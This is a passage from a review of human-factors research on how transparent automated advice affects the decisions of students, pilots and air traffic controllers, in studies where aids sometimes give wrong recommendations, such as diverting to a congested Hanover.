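- Medium transparency adds bar charts of the final scores for both vehicles.
- High transparency also shows each condition that the aid counted and the amount it added or subtracted.

When the advice was wrong, the aid's calculation had left out a condition or given it the wrong value. With the high display, anyone who compared the bars with the map could find the error, because a symbol was missing or a number didn't match. The researchers also added errors that did not change which vehicle was better, so students could not safely assume the advice was wrong just because they had found a mistake.

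Three papers from this group illustrate the results well: *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), and *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the change from the less transparent display to the more transparent one.

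| Experiment | How often the aid erred | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023, medium to high | Some error in 10% or 35% of missions, depending on the group | 88% to 94% | 67% to 65% in the 10% group |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024, low to high | Wrong advice in 25% | 85% to 91% | 72% to 73% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first experiment, low to high | Wrong advice in 20% | 88% to 92% | No significant change |

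The 2023 acceptance figures are based on a stricter standard, since students also had to judge correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. In a second experiment in the 2025 paper, participants again accepted right advice more often, but how often they rejected wrong advice did not change significantly.

The 2025 paper also pooled six of the group's experiments. With high transparency, students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

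Some of the benefit came only with practice. In the second 2025 experiment, students who started with the high display did no better than those who started with the low one. In the third block of 50 missions, students with the high display were clearly better at telling right advice from wrong (d = 0.60). A pilot who opens a detailed explanation for the first time during a real diversion may therefore gain little from it.

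### Why acceptance alone is a poor measure

Suppose students complete 400 missions like those in the 2024 experiment, with right advice in 300 and wrong advice in 100. The first two rows below apply the students' rates from that experiment. The last row describes an invented display that persuades people without informing them.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
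|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 255 | 72 | 28 | 327 |
| High transparency | 273 | 73 | 27 | 346 |
| Persuasive (invented) | 273 | 54 | 46 | 327 |

The persuasive display does as well as the high-transparency display when measured by how often people accept right advice. But it produces no more correct decisions than the low-transparency display, and people follow wrong advice in 18 more cases than with that display. This would be a bad trade for an aircrew, because refusing a good airport usually leads to another acceptable one, while accepting a full airport can use up the fuel reserve.

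Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity) from a general leaning toward agreement (bias). If H is the share of right advice that people accept and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The low display scores about 1.6, the high one 2.0 and the persuasive one 1.4. (The paper averages each student's own score and gets 1.79 and 2.18 for the two real displays.) Bias is

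c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

and a more negative value means a stronger leaning toward agreement. It moves from −0.23 with the low display to −0.36 with the high one, and would reach −0.62 with the persuasive one.

With the high display, students became better at telling good advice from bad, but also readier to agree. These effects roughly cancelled out when the advice was wrong, so nearly all of the benefit was that students refused good advice less often. If they had become no readier to agree, the gain in sensitivity would have let them accept about 89% of the right advice and reject about 77% of the wrong advice.

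### Whether explanations increase reliance on wrong advice

The pooled results suggest that explanations don't reduce how often people follow wrong advice, which a crew facing the Hanover recommendation would need them to do. The results don't support the claim that explanations generally make people follow wrong advice more often.

Results from other experiments are mixed. In three of the studies reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, transparency made people more likely to accept right proposals and to reject wrong ones. But Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bhaskara's team in which more transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling it from right advice.

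The aid's reliability may explain part of the difference. In the 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people an aid that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions. With medium transparency, people using the less reliable aid rejected more of its correct advice. High transparency removed this problem, presumably because people could check each recommendation instead of relying on the aid's reputation. But with high transparency, people rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid and only 65% from the more reliable one. They seem to have checked less when the aid was more reliable. This is worrying because aviation systems have to be far more reliable than 90%, although medium transparency did no better in the 90% group.

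*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) found that when automation was more transparent, people verified its advice less and their decisions were no more accurate. Checking less saves time when the display already contains everything relevant, but it becomes dangerous when a relevant fact is somewhere else, as with the traffic at Hanover.

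Researchers have tried several ways to make people use the extra information more critically, including showing how confident the aid is. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the 131 students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Highly confident advice was right 90% of the time, and somewhat confident advice was right 60% of the time. Students rejected 74% of the wrong advice with the lower label and 64% with the higher one, but they also accepted less of the right advice when the label was lower. The labels changed which advice students doubted but did not improve their overall accuracy.

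In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants received a message whenever their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display. The message did not improve their use of the advice either.

A system can also let people ask for an explanation, as EASA's EXP-16 requires. Tatasciore and colleagues reasoned in 2025 that people would pay more attention to information they had chosen to see. Students in their two experiments chose the high display in 39% and 43% of missions. They asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult, but about a fifth never asked, and having the choice did not improve their decisions. This counts against relying on explanations on request, because a crew that sees nothing odd about Hanover has little reason to ask.

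Higher stakes have had inconsistent effects. In the experiment by Loft's team, people checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice when mistakes cost more, but their workload rose. The first 2025 experiment also used a cash bonus to set the stakes, but showed no effect on accuracy.

The bar charts in this task showed the arithmetic that produced the advice, including any errors, so a careful student could always find the mistake. An explanation written by a language model might not allow this, because it could give fluent reasons that played no part in the ranking. EASA leaves this validity problem open in EXP-17. The vehicle experiments did not test such explanations, but they give no reason to expect operators to check prose more closely than a chart.

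### The cost in time and workload

In most of these experiments, people decided faster when the display explained more. In the 2023 experiment, people whose display gave a high level of explanation took 13.5 seconds on average to make a correct decision, compared with 18.0 seconds for those with a medium level, and they rated their workload slightly lower. In the 2024 experiment, more explanation saved about a second.

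These comparisons all involve a display that already explained something. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) included a group with no extra information. That group took 14.2 seconds to make correct decisions, compared with 19.9 seconds with the medium display and 15.7 with the high display. Workload followed the same pattern, at 51, 59 and 53 on a 100-point scale. The medium display gave final scores without showing how the aid had reached them, so a student who wanted to check one probably had to redo the sum. The high display showed the sum in symbols. A crew could likewise take longer to check a bare score for Hanover than one broken into its parts.

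The format of an explanation also matters. The Western Australian group suggests that its displays saved time, when some text-based designs did not, because they used symbols and charts. Van de Merwe and colleagues found only two increases in workload, and one came from a robot that gave explanations in text. Participants' ratings rose mainly for physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

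In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The shorter deadline made them less accurate and increased their workload. More transparency improved accuracy, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. Both deadlines were longer than the second or two that some emergencies allow.

Too much information can also undo the benefit of an explanation. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues in which people monitored a robotic squad member. Their awareness improved when the display showed reasons and predicted outcomes, but the improvement disappeared when it also showed uncertainty. In another experiment, by Wright and colleagues, software recommended a new route for a convoy because of dense fog. Adding the time of the fog report seemed to create ambiguity and did not improve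 people's decisions. A pilot would want to know how old a fog report is, so the problem may have been that participants had no clear way to use that information.

### Nuclear control rooms and ships

Experiments with licensed nuclear operators produced some of the most encouraging results and one of the least encouraging. Skraaning and Jamieson's 2021 study, as summarised by van de Merwe and colleagues, included three simulator experiments. Two of them made the automation of individual pieces of equipment more transparent, mainly by showing automatic activity next to the component it affected. In those two experiments, the added transparency led operators to find the work less complex, respond faster to faults, notice more deviations and complete more of their goals.

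Operators' situation awareness improved only when spoken feedback gave the reason for a failure as well as the name of the failed equipment. This supports giving reasons, though the only evidence is the operators' own ratings on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART).

In the remaining experiment, software ran a cold start of the whole plant, and two extra displays showed the software's current step, alerts, and past and planned actions. Operators' awareness and workload did not change, but they noticed fewer deviations and checked the plant less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators had trouble following the plant and the software together, and that the separate displays drew their attention. For a cockpit, this favours marking arriving traffic on the map the crew already uses over adding a page about the diversion aid. But the automation was far more extensive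 than in the other two experiments, so the placement of the displays may not have caused the decline.

The maritime evidence is more limited. Patton and colleagues recruited 128 people online for a simplified naval task. Each steered a ship and watched six others to find the one that was hunting or shadowing it. An aid highlighted the likeliest suspect, and half the participants also saw an explanation of why. The aid made people faster and more accurate, but the explanation had little effect on any measure. The task already required participants to remember several ships' movements, so they may have had no attention left for reading it.

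*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes that displays for autonomous cargo ships show which collision-avoidance rule a manoeuvre follows and adjust the detail to the operator's state. Showing the rule is promising because navigators already know the rules and can judge whether the right one is being applied. Pilots have no comparable rule for choosing between diverting to Hanover and diverting to Berlin, so a diversion aid would have to explain its choice another way.

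### Varying the explanation and the automation together

To learn whether explanations make up for awareness lost to automation, researchers would have to vary both the explanations and the automation in one experiment and then make the automation fail, and very few have come close to doing this. When Gegoff and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment, they knew of no earlier one that had separated the effect of extra information from the effect of a recommendation.

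In one experiment, 142 students worked with no, medium or high information, and each completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendation was wrong in 17.5% of missions. The difference between missions with and without a recommendation resembles the one between EASA's Levels 1A and 1B.

The researchers expected extra information to help most when students had to choose a vehicle themselves. Instead, it improved accuracy only when they also had a recommendation. This difference is uncertain because the interaction between information and recommendation was not statistically significant. Overall, students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions when they had a recommendation, compared with 85% when they didn't, and they chose about a second faster.

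The recommendation seemed to make students examine the information less closely. After each choice, those with medium or high information had to judge whether that information had been accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The gap is tiny, but the students knew the question was coming, which probably made them check more carefully than they otherwise would have. The main accuracy figures combine missions with right and wrong advice, so they don't show how much a wrong recommendation lowers accuracy, or whether an explanation reduces that effect.

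More revealing displays did harm in the US Army's experiment on handovers, perhaps because the task differed from choosing vehicles. The students choosing vehicles could give each recommendation their full attention, whereas someone monitoring automation has to divide their attention between the display and the situation.

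## Simulator studies with pilots

Many pilots have followed an aid's bad advice in simulators, even though they should be better able to catch its mistakes than the students who chose between uncrewed vehicles. Those students had little to go on except the screen, while pilots have other instruments, years of training and usually a plan of their own. How many pilots followed the bad advice depended on how the aid presented it and on what they were doing before it appeared. Most of these aids followed fixed rules or a script, though a few used learned models.

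### Warnings and cues

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots of modern airliners to fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes missed a problem and sometimes reported one that didn't exist. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), when the group used a false engine-fire warning, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a real fire. A fire warning only informs the crew, so a learned model that produced one would come closest to EASA's Level 1A.

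Some of this may have been reasonable, because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, while a spreading fire can destroy it. A pilot who is unsure therefore has good reason to act. But the other indicators were available, and checking them should take only seconds.

Mosier and colleagues also told some pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. When pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they often remembered supporting evidence that had never appeared. Interviews are therefore an unreliable way to find out why a pilot accepted an aid's output.

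*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA report by Linda Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 students rather than pilots. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and told them what to press. The aid missed six events, and students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. In six other events, the aid's instruction contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed the wrong instruction 3.92 times on average, even though they knew that the gauges and the map were always right.

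The aid still raised the number of correct responses from about 84 to 89, because it was right in the other 88 events. Students found the task equally difficult with and without it. They seem to have relied on it because that was easier than watching four gauges. Too much trust in the aid doesn't explain their errors, since they guessed that it detected about 81% of events and it actually detected 94%.

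NASA's ICEPro works out how far ice has narrowed the limits within which the aircraft can fly safely and marks the new limits on the pilot's displays, but it doesn't tell the pilot what to do. In *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection*, 29 pilots flew an approach and a missed approach with simulated icing, some with ICEPro and some without. Pilots with ICEPro had fewer potentially dangerous upsets and less exposure to loss of control once an upset had begun. Their workload did not measurably change. They also reported being much more aware of the danger, but the researchers didn't test this.

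Pilots may see less point in a warning about something they already watch closely. The European project SafeTeam trained a model on flight data from airlines including Iberia and Pegasus to predict when an Airbus A320 will make an unstable approach, such as one that is too fast or too high. The crew receives a text message with no recommended action (SafeTeam Consortium, *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations*, 2025). This is another aid close to Level 1A, and the crew can override it by ignoring the message.

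In focus groups, pilots said they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to correct it, so the tool would be nice to have but wouldn't affect their initial decisions. They may be right, but unstable approaches still contribute to many runway incidents, so crews evidently don't always correct an unstable approach or abandon the landing when they recognise one. A simulator study could show whether crews act earlier when they get the tool's message. The result would depend on how much notice the message gives, which the developers planned to work out with pilots and safety managers.

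### Where the ice is, or what to do about it

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared a display that informs with one that recommends. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a *status* display that showed where ice was building up, and nine had a *command* display that showed them how to respond. The location of the ice is important because ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite response to ice on the wing. In EASA's terms, the status display is close to Level 1A and the command display to Level 1B.

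Both displays helped pilots when accurate, but pilots with inaccurate displays did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was greatest with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A pilot given a wrong command can follow it without working out a response, whereas a pilot shown the wrong location for the ice still has to work one out, and may notice in the process that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should.

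Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This fits the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues found between analysing information and selecting an action. However, a pilot needs enough time and knowledge to work out what to do from a status display. A pilot who has never encountered tail icing might gain little from a display that correctly identifies it.

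A display can also show how confident the aid is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such a display with an icing aid based on a neural network. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its confidence change during the approach. The second group had fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

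This result is more encouraging than that of the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which confidence labels did not improve students' overall accuracy. The results may differ because the aircraft gave the pilots feedback. If they responded to the wrong kind of ice, the aircraft kept getting slower or harder to control, and a fall in the aid's confidence helped them interpret this. A crew that diverts to Hanover gets no such feedback until it joins the queue there.

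### Route advice that took the forecast as certain

The problem with the Hanover ranking is not new. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a desktop planning tool and asked them to route flights around bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each used one of three versions of the tool:

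- **Sketching:** the pilot drew a route, and the computer worked out its fuel, time and best altitudes.
- **Advice on request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic advice:** the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

The versions that gave advice were closest to Level 1B. They searched for routes using fixed rules and treated the forecast as certain. Pilots could see the limits each suggestion was based on, but not how safe the route would be if the forecast was wrong. They could refuse a suggestion by changing the limits or drawing another route.

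The table shows how many of the ten pilots with each version made each choice in three of the four test flights.

| Choice | Sketching | Advice on request | Automatic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1: the computer's route, close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight 2: the quicker side of a storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Flight 3: a poor route between severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On the second flight, the advice clearly helped. Four pilots with the sketching version flew south of the storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots with that version never looked at the wind map and so missed the headwind.

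On the third flight, the computer automatically suggested a bad route, between two large thunderstorms in Texas that could have grown and merged. Four of the ten pilots who received this suggestion accepted it, while only one of the ten who sketched chose such a route. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 15% of the time. The first flight provides stronger statistical evidence that advice influences pilots' choices, though the computer's route there was acceptable.

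Layton and colleagues did not think the pilots had accepted the advice blindly. Nine of the ten pilots who received automatic advice explored clearly different routes in detail on the third flight, more than in either of the other groups. Several worked out the better western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, and went back to the eastern route the computer had suggested without examining it as critically as the western one. One pilot accepted the eastern route but said afterwards that the western one was preferable.

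The first flight suggests why sketching made pilots more careful. Pilots who sketched a route past the storm had to choose each leg. At one point they zoomed in and saw how close the next leg came to the storm, which led them to ask what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots given a finished route mostly looked at the whole map, where the route seemed fine. A paragraph about the computer's method might not have helped them, because they needed a reason to look closely at the leg near the storm.

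Sketching also led to poor routes. One pilot flew all the way around the weather on the third flight and used 24% more fuel than necessary. Another chose the poor eastern route without any advice, picking one leg at a time and never comparing whole routes. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the simple rule that designers should avoid automation to keep people involved. They suggested having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose. For the Hamburg crew, a similar display might show Hanover beside Berlin, but the crew could still overlook a third airport better than both.

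The same group later reported results from 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* found that an early recommendation affected both how people assessed the situation and which route they preferred. If so, asking for the pilot's approval at the end is a weak safeguard, because the recommendation has already changed the pilot's view of the weather.

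### Hints before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by helping pilots before they had a decision to make. All four versions of their aid had a map and a table of nearby airports, with weather, runway, fuel and other data. The first version showed only this information, and only after something had gone wrong. The second also recommended up to three airports at that point. The third gave *continuous support*. It was available throughout the flight and marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red, but never ranked the airports by suitability. The fourth marked possible problems in normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency.

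The recommendations would be closest to Level 1B, and the hints to Level 1A. Colours showed which criteria an airport failed to meet, but nothing explained how the formula combined the criteria. Pilots could pick any airport, and those who received recommendations could edit the criteria used to generate them.

The 32 pilots flew alone in a desktop simulator with some real controls. Each dealt with an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic, and the closure of Hamburg, always in that order. The aid's recommendations in the first two emergencies were reasonable, so pilots had some reason to trust it by the time it suggested Hanover. If a pilot asked about traffic there, the researchers said that the airport was running out of space. A pilot who chose Hanover therefore had not considered traffic.

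| Version of the aid | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant (p = 0.02, in a test for an increase only), though it would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for comparing three versions with the table. The two pilots with recommendations who thought of traffic had both set the recommendations aside and reasoned for themselves. Knowing in general that the aid considered only what was in its table was evidently not enough to make pilots think of traffic. A specific warning about traffic might work better, but the study didn't test one.

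The evidence for continuous support is weaker. Three pilots with the combined version chose Hanover, compared with six who had only recommendations. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. Continuous support on its own did no better than the combined version. One reason was that the aid marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots without colours dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. Several who saw red found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe. An aid meant only to inform can still push pilots toward an airport by highlighting some information.

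Recommendations also saved less time than one might expect. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table, but the 85-second gain, from recommendations alone, fell just short of statistical significance. During the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, a difference that also fell just short. Many pilots with the combined version had already picked Casablanca for an urgent case, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while pilots with only the recommendation had to check it from scratch. When Hamburg was closed and there was no urgency, the version made no difference to speed.

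Pilots can agree with an aid without relying on it. In the medical case, all but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had only the table. Fourteen pilots said they would normally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

Preparation helped less when it did not match the emergency. The pilots took several minutes to handle the engine failure, and by then the aircraft had moved and their understanding of the situation was out of date. Before Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

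### What pilots preferred

In interviews, 30 of Zhang's 32 pilots said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the plain table gave them. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All of them accepted the coloured hints, which one pilot called "less patronizing" than recommendations. These preferences are a poor guide to performance, since half of the pilots who had only the hints still chose Hanover, partly because of a colour they disagreed with.

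Some pilots said the table would reduce their workload, and nine said continuous support helped them keep track of the situation or get used to the aid. The researchers measured neither workload nor situation awareness, so the study can't show whether the pilots were right.

The pilots' questions are more useful for designing explanations. Only three asked why the aid had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted its criteria. Seventeen asked exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve. EASA's suggested contents for an explanation lean toward reasoning and weights, but a clear label on the fuel column would have answered more of these pilots' questions than a chart of weights.

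### Negotiation and automatic action

None of the aids tested changed the aircraft's route by itself, so pilots could always refuse by doing something else. These experiments are therefore most informative about Level 1. They don't show how quickly a pilot would notice an unwanted turn at Level 2A, or whether a pilot who cancelled it would know what else to undo.

Editing the criteria in Zhang's aid comes closest to the negotiation that EASA expects at Level 2B. Pilots did this in at least five of the 48 decisions made with recommendations. Some disagreed with a preset limit, while others wondered why their preferred airport was missing. One pilot could not get the aid to recommend his choice however he changed the criteria, so he reconsidered it, as he might have if a good colleague had objected.

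Other pilots relaxed criteria until their favourite airport appeared, then took the new recommendation as confirmation, although it showed only that the airport met the loosened criteria. EASA wants a Level 2B system to accept the operator's arguments, and such a system could give the same false reassurance. Keeping the original objection on the screen would help, for instance by showing that Berlin came first only after the pilot had removed the limit on runway conditions.

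The European project HAIKU has built more ambitious prototypes for simulations with licensed pilots, including the FOCUS startle aid and the COMBI diversion aid described earlier. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* uses the prototypes to try out 165 design requirements, which the design teams found acceptable. The developers were judging a design method, so their assessment does not show whether COMBI lowers a crew's workload or helps the crew catch a bad recommendation.

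Because Level 2B depends on shared situation awareness, a trial of COMBI at that level would need to check whether the crew and the software were using the same facts, as well as whether they agreed on an airport. They could easily agree on Hanover without either having taken the traffic into account.

The HAIKU paper also says that its assistants don't use large language models because the EU's AI Act currently rules these out for safety-critical systems, on the grounds that they can invent facts. This seems too strong, since the Act's rules for high-risk systems depend mainly on a system's purpose rather than the type of model it uses. The concern about invented facts is still a good one, because a pilot negotiating with a fluent assistant would need to know whether its statement about parking at Hanover came from the airport or from the model.

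### What a simulator leaves out

The simulation was less realistic partly because Zhang and colleagues tested one pilot at a time, as pairs would have been too hard to recruit. In an airliner, the other pilot might have asked about traffic. One captain in the study said that in a real cockpit he held back his own opinion so that the first officer would think independently. Several pilots wanted an aid to likewise show its recommendation only after they had made a choice. A second person may not reduce errors, though. In another of Skitka's experiments with students, pairs made about as many errors with an automated aid as people working alone.

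In a real diversion, the airline or air traffic control might have mentioned the traffic at Hanover before the crew asked. Zhang's researchers gave such information only when a pilot asked for it. This was a sensible way to find out what the pilots would think to ask about, but it probably made a bad diversion more likely than on a real flight.

Other differences make pilots perform better in a simulator than they would on an ordinary flight. Besides expecting trouble, the volunteers are rested, have just had the aid explained to them, and do not have to fly home afterward. They may also perform worse because they have used the aid for an hour or two at most and nobody will be hurt if they are wrong. Researchers cannot easily tell how far these influences cancel out.

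Rare failures are the hardest thing to reproduce. Pilots received bad advice on one in four flights in Layton's study and in one in three emergencies in Zhang's. The pilots in Zhang's study had a median of 2,500 flight hours and had carried out a median of 1.5 diversions. If a real diversion aid gave bad advice once in 1,000 diversions, it would take nearly 700 pilots with similar experience to produce one failure. Almost every pilot who received bad advice would be seeing it for the first time, and many would hardly have used the aid in a real emergency before.

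This makes a diversion aid different from automation that pilots use on every flight. The danger with an autopilot is that pilots stop checking it after it has worked well for thousands of hours. Pilots may have little experience with a diversion aid and may trust it because of its reputation or because the rest of the cockpit works so well. Continuous support would let them use the aid on quiet flights, when they could compare its hints with their own judgment. It would also give them more time to become complacent, and a 90-minute study can't show which effect would be larger.

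Long use of automation may also weaken the skills pilots need to reject bad advice. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reported on research suggesting that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. The pilots who avoided Hanover had learned to plan diversions without an aid, but pilots who have always had one might not think of the traffic, even when shown only a plain table.

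Researchers could get closer to these conditions by adding one unannounced error to airline pilots' regular simulator training after the pilots have used an aid for a year or more. Each pilot would provide only one useful result, so the study would need hundreds of pilots and the cooperation of several airlines. Zhang and colleagues suggest analysing incident reports once such aids are in service, which would capture the real pressures but would come too late to help the first crews who use the aids.

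## Simulator studies with air traffic controllers

Most problems in air traffic control have several safe solutions, so a controller who refuses a machine's advice has not necessarily caught a mistake. The pilots who accepted Hanover, by contrast, had overlooked a fact that made it a bad choice. En-route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports, must keep every pair of aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two aircraft are on course to break both limits at once, the controller can change the level, heading or speed of either one. Controllers seldom use speed, because airliners at high altitude fly close to their performance limits and can't speed up or slow down much.

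Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are going to cross at right angles. The controller can turn the first behind the second, turn the second behind the first, or have one of them climb. All of these are safe, so a controller may reject a machine's solution just because they prefer another.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers disguised controllers' own earlier solutions as its advice. They published the experiment in 2014 and developed the idea behind it in a 2016 article. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) covers both. Strategic conformance is the team's term for how closely a machine's apparent way of solving problems matches the operator's.

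Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. All the aircraft stayed at one level, so the controllers could change only headings and speeds. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points to hide that scenarios were repeated. After a two-week break, the controllers returned to work with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advice was the controller's own solution to the same conflict, and half was a colleague's solution, which was different but also worked. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

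They accepted 75% of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues', and they responded about a second faster to their own. But this means that they rejected 64 of 256 of their own solutions. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives the number as 61.)

Altogether, the controllers rejected 175 of 512 pieces of advice, or 34%. All of the advice would have worked, so the rejections did not indicate machine errors. The instructions probably raised the rejection rate, because the researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and had encouraged them to find solutions they preferred.

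Even a much lower rate would make overrides a poor signal of error. Suppose an aid gives unsafe advice once in 1,000 cases, and controllers reject it along with a quarter of the safe advice. An engineer looking for faults in the override log would then have to search through about 251 rejections to find the one piece of unsafe advice, because the rest would be differences of opinion.

The controllers also accepted more of the advice when they were busier, 75% in heavy traffic compared with 57% in light traffic. Westin suggests that they did not fully evaluate it under time pressure. An override log could therefore make an aid look better in heavy traffic because the controllers had less time to find fault with it.

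The experiment also compared step 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the aid acted only if the controller approved its advice within 15 seconds, with step 6, where it acted unless the controller vetoed the advice within that time. The two steps produced no detectable difference, because the controllers had only one planned conflict at a time and nearly always answered before the time ran out.

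### Why controllers disagreed with themselves

The controllers might have rejected their own solutions because their habits varied, because they distrusted machines, or because the display did not make the reasons clear. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn) tested these possibilities with five experienced controllers and nine trainees in Sweden.

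Each participant solved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand. Seven consistently steered the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, four consistently steered it in front, and three did each twice. But only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. So controllers seem to have stable general strategies but vary the details. A replay of one particular solution could match a controller's general strategy and still look wrong to that controller on a given day.

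To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told the experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation. The five accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so acceptance could hardly differ between the two labels. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own. Some also admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, and controllers can reject advice simply because they prefer another solution, so acceptance rates are an imperfect measure of agreement.

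The trainees used two displays, one of which showed more fully which headings and speeds would cause a conflict. They said this display made the reasons for the advice easier to understand, but they did not accept more of the advice when using it. They accepted 78% of the solutions based on their own style and 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Variation in controllers' habits is the best supported of the three explanations, though the groups were too small to rule out the other two.

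### Advice matched to the controller's style

The European project MAHALO used machine learning to produce some of the advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, analyses the results of 32 of the 34 controllers recruited in Italy and Sweden. The Italian controllers had an average of 21 years of experience, and the Swedish ones had 17.

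The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a program that handled routine traffic and suggested a new heading when two aircraft were in conflict. The advice came from three sources:

- **Personal:** a solution that matched the controller's own habits.
- **Group:** the output of a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- **Optimised:** the output of a reinforcement learning system that tried to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible and ignored controllers' preferences.

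The researchers had planned to train a network for each controller, but six solutions to each conflict were too few. They built the personal advice themselves from patterns in each controller's solutions, so the study tests personal advice but not whether a machine can learn to give it.

The table shows which advice received higher ratings for agreement, along with how far apart the optimised advice aimed to keep the aircraft.

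| Simulation | Separation in the optimised advice | Advice with higher agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, second conflict | 7.7 nautical miles | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, first conflict | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, second conflict | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

The researchers conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their results are too mixed to support such a strong conclusion. In the first Italian conflict, controllers preferred the optimised advice to advice based on their own habits. The optimised advice came early and called for a turn of only about 15 degrees, so they may have recognised it as better than what they usually did.

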